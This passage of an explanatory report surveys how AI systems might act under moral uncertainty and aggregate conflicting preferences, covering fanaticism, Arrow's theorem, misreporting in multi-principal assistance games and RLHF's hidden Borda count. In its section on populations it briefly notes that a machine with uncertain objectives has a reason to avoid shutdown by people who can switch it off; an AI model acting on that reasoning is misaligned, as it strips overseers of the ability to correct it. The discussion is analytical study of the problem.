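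There are also strong arguments against fanaticism. Given some modest further assumptions, a fanatical agent will sometimes give up something of value to avoid information, which is a bad trait in a machine that is meant to ask people questions. Capping how much value can be at stake would prevent fanaticism, but then saving one person's life could count for less because the agent had already saved others. The agent could instead ignore very small probabilities, but if it does so repeatedly, it can end up running a large risk.

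### Choices that every theory rejects

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, partly because it doesn't need exchange rates. Gustafsson has since given it up because of cases like the following. An agent finds two theories equally probable. It is about to read a new paper that supports one of them, and it will then have a credence of 0.6 in that theory. After reading the paper, it has to choose between a bold option and a moderate one:

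| Option | Worth on the theory the paper supports | Worth on the other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent will take the bold option whichever theory the paper supports. The paper has a 60% chance of supporting the true theory, whichever that is. Before the agent reads the paper, always being bold therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on either theory, while always being moderate is worth 4. The agent will still take the bold option, even though it can see in advance that doing so is worse on both theories.

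My Favourite Option, Borda voting and variance normalisation over the available options all give the same bad result, because with only two options each rule follows the theory with more credence. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed. The bold option gains one point if the theory with credence 0.6 is right and loses three if the other is right, so the agent takes it only if it values a point on the first theory more than twice as much as a point on the second. The theories swap roles between the two cases, so the agent can't meet this condition in both and will be bold in at most one.

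The options in this example depend on the paper's argument, which may look contrived, but Gustafsson gives a longer example in which they don't and the outcome is the same. An agent could avoid the bad plan by committing to a plan before reading the paper, but it would then be ignoring new moral evidence.

Normalising over all possible options might also help. To make this work, MacAskill and colleagues weight the options by the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would start from before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on probabilities it held in the past. He concludes that expected choiceworthiness may be the best rule available even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. Applying an arbitrary rate consistently at least stops the agent from working against every theory it takes seriously.

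### Should moral doubt affect the choice at all?

The assistant might also be unsure which of these rules is correct. If it is divided between My Favourite Theory and expected choiceworthiness, it doesn't know whether to read Bob's messages or ask his friend. It then needs a rule for choosing between rules, and it could be unsure about that rule too. The philosopher Brian Weatherson considers this regress a decisive objection to the project of finding rules for acting under moral uncertainty.

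Andrew Sepielli replies that accounting for more of one's uncertainty can be better than accounting for less, even if nobody can account for all of it. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rules' evaluations of the options converge as the agent moves up the levels. The agent could then know what to do without knowing which rule is right. If the assumptions fail, a designer still has to stop at some level, like anyone making a decision in limited time.

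Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, think moral doubt should make no difference to what an agent does. Weatherson argues that someone who acts on moral probabilities has a "fetishistic" concern with rightness as such, when they should care about things like Bob's privacy or Alice's peace of mind. Hedden accepts a narrower version of the charge. He objects to hedging, which means choosing whatever minimises the expected degree of wrongness, but not to thinking harder about a difficult moral question.

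Hedden also questions the comparison between moral and factual uncertainty. Someone who gives a friend rat poison from a bottle labelled as painkillers has no way of knowing what is in it, so we need a standard that takes their ignorance into account. Basic moral truths may be different, because if people can discover them by thinking, they are never out of reach in this way. Hedden offers this argument tentatively and admits that its assumption about how people discover moral truths is open to dispute.

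Even if moral truths can be discovered in principle, an agent may have to act before it knows them. Tarsney points out that moral philosophers have not reached consensus after centuries of argument, and that people once widely accepted practices such as slavery that now seem repugnant. He argues that rational choice should follow from an agent's beliefs about what is worth doing, so an agent with divided beliefs should sometimes hedge. Abelard Podgorski argues, more technically, that when an agent's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, ignoring the moral beliefs can lead it to choose an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

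The fetishism objection is also weaker against a machine because it is a criticism of a person's motives. Bob has more reason to care whether the assistant reads his messages than what motivates its choice. Hedden's other objections, about exchange rates and theories that don't fit on a scale, apply to machines as much as to people.

### Building agents with several moral theories

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that intelligent machines should act under moral uncertainty. As *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes it, his framework covers theories whose scores can be compared, theories whose scores can't, and theories that only rank options. The paper applies this framework to AI models based on different ethical theories. When a theory only ranks options, the paper uses the corresponding model's probabilities only to order those options, because a probability does not measure choiceworthiness.

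Bogosian gave no algorithms or experiments, but Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman supplied some in 2021 in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained agents on tiny grids in versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is heading for several people and the agent can divert it towards someone else. Under a utilitarian theory, everyone harmed counts, while under a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, only those harmed by the agent's actions count.

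One of their methods, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training adjusts each theory's votes to serve that theory as well as possible. When the agent faced a single dilemma, the theory with the higher credence always won, no matter how many people were on the track, because neither theory gained anything by holding back votes. When a second dilemma with unknown stakes followed, the votes became somewhat more sensitive to the number of people at risk.

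Another version of the dilemma had a compromise. The agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group of X people:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

With Nash voting, the agent never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, apart from a few training errors. With variance voting, which adapts variance normalisation to sequences of actions, it chose the compromise when its credences in the two theories were similar. But variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a doomsday button that would harm a great many people. Pressing the button was wrong under both theories, yet having it available made the agent less willing to divert the trolley, much as the possibility of posting Bob's messages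 online led the assistant to read them.

Ecoffet and Lehman connected these flaws to a voting theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If a voting rule involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, then one predetermined voter decides everything. Variance voting respects unanimity, but an irrelevant option such as the doomsday button can change its result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but doesn't always respect unanimity. They also had to set the credences by hand, and they left open how an agent could revise them from experience.

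Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, describe a planner that can use numerical values for one moral theory and a list of duties for another, without converting both into a single score. It chooses a whole sequence of actions using a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a decision-maker imagines looking back on a choice from each of its possible outcomes. They tested the planner on the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

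Some earlier work treats the correct morality as one hidden utility function that the agent learns about from indirect evidence, as a robot learns a person's preferences in an assistance game. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) criticises this approach, arguing that maximising expected reward makes behaviour moral only if the reward itself measures what is morally good, right or fitting.

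Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust an agent's credences in moral theories to its circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue. The country is under blockade, and the robot has little time to work out whether the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the left room is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for that room by 0.1. After rescaling, the credences for the left room are about 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in the duty to rescue, while those for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

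Using different credences for different options has a strange consequence. In another version of the example, both theories prefer the left room:

| Theory | Left room: score (credence) | Right room: score (credence) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0.13) |
| Rules, with calculation when no rule fits | 4 (0.4) | 3 (0.87) |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right although both theories favour going left. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. Szabo and Modgil conclude from the robot's case that methods which ignore context are too limited.

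A better explanation is that the adjustment treats the robot's doubt about a fact, whether the blockade will last, as doubt about utilitarianism. If there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end soon and make the insulin unnecessary, the utilitarian value of saving it falls from 1 to 0.5. The robot's credence in utilitarianism can stay at 0.6 for both rooms, and a robot that maximizes expected choiceworthiness will then never choose an option that every theory ranks below another.

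## How can a system serve many people who want different things?

So far this report has mostly considered a machine with one user, uncertain about what that user wants or what morality requires. Many systems serve a family, an office or a whole country, whose members want different things. Suppose a system has to choose A or B for ten people, and the outcome is worth 1 to each person who gets the option they want and 0 to everyone else.

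### Doubt and disagreement

If the system knows that all ten want the same thing, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they want A, then choosing A has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it knows that six of them want A and four want B, choosing A is also worth 6, but the two situations differ once the system can ask people what they want.

| What the system does | All ten agree, 60% likely on A | Six want A, four want B |
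|---|---|---|
| Choose A without asking | 6 | 6 |
| Ask one person at random and follow the answer | 10 | 5.2 |
| Ask everyone, then choose | 10 | 6 |

When the ten agree, asking one person removes all doubt and raises the expected value from 6 to 10. When they are split, the system gains nothing by asking everyone, because at least four people will be disappointed whatever the answers are. Following one person's answer lowers the expected value to 5.2, because that person has a 40% chance of being in the minority (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2).

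A designer could describe either group with a single distribution over utility functions, giving 60% to the function that favours A and 40% to the one that favours B. In both groups, these are the chances that a person picked at random wants A or B, but they leave out how much the system can learn about everyone else from one person's wishes. To include this, the system needs probabilities for lists of utility functions, with one function for each person. The possible lists are all A's or all B's if the ten people agree, while every possible list has six A's and four B's if they are split. A system with only the single distribution would calculate that asking one person in the divided group yields 10, when it yields 5.2 on average. It might also treat the minority's answers as errors, which matters when developers train systems on many people's ratings.

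A system should handle its own uncertainty about what people want differently from disagreement among them. If an option C were worth 0.7 to everyone, the system should still ask the group that agrees what it wants, because asking yields 10 and C only 7. For the divided group, C is the best choice available.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

These calculations add up everyone's utility, and Harsanyi gave an argument for doing so in 1955. His theorem has three assumptions:

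- Each person's evaluation of risky options follows expected utility theory.
- So does the overall evaluation of what is best for the group.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the risks turn out.

It follows that the overall value of an option is a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

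Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this from a simple case of sharing fruit. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is worth 1 to each of them and a coconut 0. An apple is worth 0.6 to Alice, and a strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob. Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Apple for Alice, strawberry for Bob | Coconuts for both |
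| Second toss | Apple for Alice, coconut for Bob | Coconut for Alice, strawberry for Bob |

Either toss gives Alice a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry. The tosses are equally good for each person, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Let V be the overall value of an outcome, with Alice's fruit first, and let two coconuts have a value of 0. Then

½ V(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(apple, coconut) + ½ V(coconut, strawberry).

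Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people their fruit is the sum of the values of giving each person theirs alone. An apple is as good for Alice as a 60% chance of a banana, so V(apple, coconut) is 0.6 × V(banana, coconut). If we write w_A for V(banana, coconut) and w_B for V(coconut, banana), the total is 0.6 × w_A + 0.5 × w_B.

Critics have attacked both Harsanyi's assumptions and the conclusions he drew from them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the overall evaluation shouldn't follow expected utility theory. If Alice and Bob have equal claims to one banana, tossing a coin for it scores no higher in an equally weighted sum than giving it to Alice, although the coin toss seems fairer. Amartya Sen argued that the theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, because the utilities come from people's attitudes to risk and may not measure wellbeing. Fleurbaey and Mongin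 (2018) revisit this criticism. Sen's objection is less troubling for a machine whose purpose is to satisfy preferences, since its designers needn't claim that the utilities measure wellbeing. But they still have to choose the weights, which the theorem doesn't specify.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose a machine can heat either Alice's room or Bob's. Both would rather be warm, but if Alice is cold she will put on a jumper, whereas Bob has poor circulation and may end up in hospital. If we score each person's warm room as 1 and cold room as 0, the machine has no reason to favour Bob. Multiplying all Bob's utilities by ten would give him the heating, but it wouldn't change any choice he makes for himself, so we can't use choices like these to determine how much weight each person's utilities should get.

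Kenneth Arrow wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, though he acknowledges that many modern economists reject them. He draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who used the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the common unit.

Nobody can measure this unit precisely, but in Bob's case a rough comparison is enough to see that a hospital stay is worse than wearing a jumper. Comparing is harder when people's stakes are similar, or when they gain by overstating them. What must be compared also depends on the rule. Adding utilities requires comparing how much each person gains or loses, while a rule that helps whoever is worst off requires comparing how well off people are.

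A machine could try treating the weights as uncertain too. Suppose it assigns equal probability to Bob's unit being worth one or ten of Alice's. If it measures in Alice's units, Bob's weight is on average 5.5 times hers. If it measures in Bob's units, Alice's weight is either 1 or 0.1, averaging 0.55, so Bob's is only about 1.8 times hers. The result depends on whose unit the machine holds fixed, as it did when the assistant compared two moral theories' scores for Alice's party.

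### Arrow's theorem

A designer who wants to avoid comparing utilities could use only people's rankings. In 1951 Arrow proved that this has a serious limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

1. **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. **Social ordering:** the result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
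3. **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
4. **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second, because it can produce a cycle among people just as it can among moral theories.

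Each way round the theorem drops a condition, or Arrow's assumption that people supply only rankings.

| Way out | What it gives up | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only preferences that share a common pattern | Unrestricted domain | People's preferences may not fit the pattern |
| Allow a group to be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C | Part of social ordering | Some group gets its way when united, and each member has a veto |
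| Borda voting | Independence | People can gain by misreporting |
| Have people grade options and compare the median grades | Rankings as the only input | Everyone must mean the same by "good" |
| Use comparable utilities | Rankings as the only input | Someone must set the weights |

The first way out works well in some everyday cases. Suppose three colleagues' favourite office temperatures are 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each likes other temperatures less the further they are from that favourite. Majority voting then ranks the temperatures without cycles and puts the middle person's favourite, 20 degrees, at the top. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this holds for any odd number of people with such preferences. The guarantee no longer holds if they also disagree about something else, such as who should pay for the heating.

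Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem holds even if people report how strong their preferences are, unless we can compare those strengths between people.

Somebody has to decide which condition to drop. Steingrüber and Baum describe letting the people affected decide as appealing because a democratic procedure might at least make a choice legitimate when nobody can show that it is correct. But a vote on voting rules also needs a voting rule, so the group has to start with one it hasn't chosen by vote.

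### Choices about who will exist

Harsanyi and Arrow both start with a fixed group of people. Some decisions also affect who will exist, for example when a health service divides its money between fertility treatment and other care. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making such high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that every complete ranking of possible populations violates some principle that most people find compelling. The simplest case involves four populations, here with illustrative numbers for welfare:

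- P: a million people with excellent lives, at welfare 100
- Q: the same million at 101, plus a vast number of other people at 1
- R: as many people as in Q, all at 2
- S: as many people as in R, all at 3.

Q is no worse than P, because the original million gain and the extra lives are worth living. If there are enough extra people, R is at least as good as Q, because everyone in R is equally well off and most people gain. S is better than R, because everyone is better off. So S must be better than P. Yet most people also think that some population with excellent lives, say P, is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large, including S.

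Eckersley proposes that the machine treat these principles as uncertain. If it can call two populations incomparable, it must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three settle the fourth. If it uses probabilities, every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so their chances of violation add up to at least 100% and at least one principle must have a 25% chance or more of being violated. For a cycle of k principles, that minimum is 1/k.

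The mathematics is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Eckersley draws. One could also conclude that one of the principles is false, and some philosophers accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be best. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build any one of these answers into a machine while people disagree so much. That is a good reason for doubt, but it depends on the disagreement as much as on the theorem.

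Uncertainty also doesn't remove the conflict when the machine has to act. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to the ranking A-B-C and 30% each to B-C-A and C-A-B, and scores first place as 2, second as 1 and third as 0. The expected scores are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. A machine that maximises expected utility will always choose A over C, even though it assigns a 60% probability to C being better. Averaging produces another complete ranking, which must violate at least one of the principles.

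Eckersley's proposal therefore has to rely on its decision rule for protection. He suggests, for example, that the machine act only if the best option is ahead by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Asking people about hard cases seems sensible, but their answers may not resolve those cases. If people find all four principles compelling and make one comparison at a time, their answers will form the same cycle.

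Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception may cover the most important case, people who can switch a machine off, because they threaten almost any goal it might have. This is why the machine with three candidate utility functions had a reason to avoid shutdown.

### When people gain by misreporting

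Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but people may not report them honestly. Suppose three people use Borda voting to choose among four candidates, with four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on. If one voter ranks them A-B-C-D and the other two B-A-C-D, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter dishonestly moves B to last place, B's total falls to 9 and A wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean-Charles de Borda answered this objection by saying that his method was meant for honest people.

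In an assistance game with one person, the human and the robot share a reward, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies games with several people, in which the robot tries to maximise the sum of their utilities but each person cares only about their own.

Suppose the three office colleagues each demonstrate a temperature, and the robot uses the average. Honest demonstrations of 18, 20 and 22 degrees give 20. But the colleague who likes 22 can demonstrate 28, which raises the average to exactly 22. Fickinger and colleagues show that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. A computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger,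 Critch and colleagues, 2020), compares this exaggeration to what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, when pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages.

The robot could use the median instead, which stays at 20 even if someone demonstrates 28. That works for temperatures because the colleagues' preferences follow a common pattern. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no such solution exists in general. If people can have any preferences and there are more than two possible outcomes, a procedure without chance either lets one person decide the outcome or sometimes leaves someone without a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Procedures that use chance do little better. Following a randomly chosen person gives everyone a reason to be honest, but in the divided group of ten it was worth only 5.2.

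People have less reason to mislead a robot if they have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose Alice and two colleagues are choosing one of three lunch suppliers by a simple vote, with ties broken at random. The suppliers are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to her. One colleague votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If Alice votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, a gain of about 0.07 from misreporting.

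Now suppose that each person first has to eat from the supplier they vote for, for as long as the group will later use the winner. By misreporting, Alice would lose 0.1 during the demonstration and gain 0.07 afterwards, so she votes honestly. For votes like this one, with three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences for which misreporting can benefit the voter falls from a third to a ninth. In the remaining ninth, the voter is nearly indifferent between their top two options. If the suppliers were worth 0.48, 0.44 and 0.08 to Alice, she would lose only 0.04 by misreporting and gain about 0.11.

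People have no reason to misreport their preferences if their own demonstration matters enough to them. When rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, the demonstration matters enough if it counts more than M times as much to each person as the robot's later behaviour. This condition may suit a robot that does one short job after long observation, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that will run an office for years, because its later behaviour matters far more to people than a few days of demonstrations.

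Even honest demonstrations may not show a robot how strong people's preferences are. Suppose A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4 to each of two people, while A is worth nothing and B is worth 1 to a third. The three will demonstrate A, A and B. The total value is 1.0 for A and 1.8 for B, but the robot can't tell this from the demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot let people take turns controlling it, and carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. This gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking. The robot still doesn't learn how strong their preferences are, so in the worst case the total falls short of the best possible by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

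### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what might happen. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) drop this assumption in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They look for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, as judged by each person's own beliefs.

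In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

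No fixed weights can produce this policy. As Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show, a robot with fixed weights gives everything to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice above that. To be Pareto optimal, the robot has to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what it has observed:

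new weight ∝ starting weight × P(observations, according to that person).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it is worth 20. The shift can build up over time. If Alice expects rain on 60% of days and Bob on 40%, and it rains on seven of ten days, Alice's weight rises from 50% to about 84%.

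Desai and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. One person thought the ground was slippery, the other was certain it wasn't, and each wanted the robot to reach a different goal. On firm ground, the robot first headed for the goal of the person who expected slipping, then turned towards the other goal after eight moves without a slip. On slippery ground, a single slip reduced to zero the weight of the person who had been certain, and no later observation could restore it.

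Whether this is fair depends partly on when we ask. Beforehand, Alice and Bob both want the bet. Afterwards, one of them has no cake. An outsider who knew the true chance of red would see something else wrong with it:

| True chance of red | Alice's expected utility from the bet | Bob's expected utility from the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 |

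Splitting the cake gives a total of 40 in every row. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because they make conflicting predictions, which can't both be right. This is a reason against applying the Pareto principle to risks when people's beliefs differ, even if the principle is sound when they know the outcomes.

The best argument for shifting weights is that people might otherwise refuse to share a machine. Critch and Russell imagine two countries that could jointly own a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. A bet that looks good to both could persuade them to cooperate. The agreement may not last, though, because the loser may want to leave once the weights have shifted. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) doubted that people would accept such a policy, since they often prefer a fair arrangement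 to an efficient but unfair one. The reviewer also thought people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

Shifting weights also rewards people for being well informed. Someone who had read bad forecasts would lose influence over decisions that had nothing to do with the weather. That is acceptable if both people knowingly agreed to the bet and the stakes are low, as they are with a cake. It is much harder to defend in a public service whose users never agreed to bet their influence on their predictions. Critch and Russell suggest helping people share information before they settle on a policy. If Alice and Bob came to agree that red and green were equally likely, and had equal weights, the robot would split the cake.

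## What does preference training do when the people who rate answers disagree?

Chatbot developers usually train one model on the judgements of many raters, so they also have to combine the wishes of people who want different things. The main method at leading AI companies is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). When raters disagree, RLHF in effect applies a voting rule, which developers may not realise they have chosen.

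### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF has three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the noisy choice model, with scores in place of utilities and the temperature set to 1. If the third step works perfectly, the chatbot ends up with

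new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score),

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose 60% of raters pick answer A and 40% pick B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that gave the two answers equally often before training will then give A 60% of the time if the optimisation strength k is 1, and 98% if k is 10. Strong optimisation can therefore almost eliminate an answer that 40% of raters prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect as "preference collapse".

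A reward model would learn the same scores whether 60% of raters preferred A and 40% preferred B, or every rater slightly preferred A and picked B by mistake 40% of the time. Because it gives each answer only one score, it has to treat disagreement as error. That makes sense for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, but less sense for questions like whether a condolence letter should mention God.

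### A majority that hardly cares

The 60–40 split also hides how much each answer matters to people. Suppose the raters value the answers like this:

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

B is much better on average. But if nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model gives A the higher score.

If the raters instead follow the noisy choice model at temperature 1, the majority, who barely prefer A, pick it only 52% of the time, and the minority pick it 27% of the time. A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.269, or about 42%, so the reward model scores B higher. Mistakes improve the result because people who hardly care choose almost at random, so those who do care decide the outcome.

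This works only if people make mistakes often enough, and make more of them when less is at stake. At temperatures below about 0.06, the majority picks A more than five times in six, so A wins again. If everyone instead picked the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the stakes, A would win 58% of comparisons. Developers who see only the win rates can't tell which kind of error produced them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their ratings would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would slightly help the majority but badly hurt the students who need the money.

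They prove that training does rank answers by average value if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The example doesn't meet this condition because opinions of A vary far more than opinions of B. They also prove that when people choose without error, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited comparisons. Numerical ratings would reveal the averages, but only if everyone used the same scale and nobody exaggerated the way the colleague who wanted a warmer office did.

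### A hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Otherwise, slightly raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so its actual win rate must be higher too. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

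Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This can be a sensible compromise, but critics say it rewards blandness. It is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in abundance. Suppose raters make no mistakes and split 60–40 for A over B, and developers add a rewording of B that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. The average win rates are now:

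- A: 60%, since it beats both versions of B 60% of the time
- B: 70%, since it beats A 40% of the time and its copy every time.

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If the developers had added a slightly worse copy of A instead, A would have won 80% of its comparisons and B 40%. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Designers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

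### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below x. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. In both, the spread represents differences between people or rating criteria, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates. A machine's uncertainty about one person's preferences normally would.

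They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models did not show which standard each rater had used. The test then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
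|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over listed scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same distribution, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from a cautious rule that ranked each answer by the low end of its predicted distribution of scores, which marked down answers that were helpful but harmful. Predicting the distribution without this rule didn't help. The test covered reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The same rule would also mark down a poem that half the raters love and half hate, even though the poem is harmless.

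Comparisons also provide little information about the size of the spread. If we double every average and every spread in the formula, the predictions stay the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of answer quality to the comparisons to help determine the averages and spreads.

### How much value can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves, so a distortion of 1 means no loss. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow the noisy choice model at some temperature T.

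If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (1 / 2T) × (1 + e^(−1/T)) / (1 − e^(−1/T))

when there are many possible answers. Without the penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at most D². At low temperatures it can reach about 1/T, or twice D.

| Temperature | Distortion no method can avoid (D) | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty (D²) |
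|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people make fewer mistakes, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average value of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. At temperature 0.2, the minority almost always picks the special answer and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so the special answer wins about half its comparisons, as do the others. No method can identify the special answer from these comparisons, and a wrong guess gives people only 40% of the possible value.

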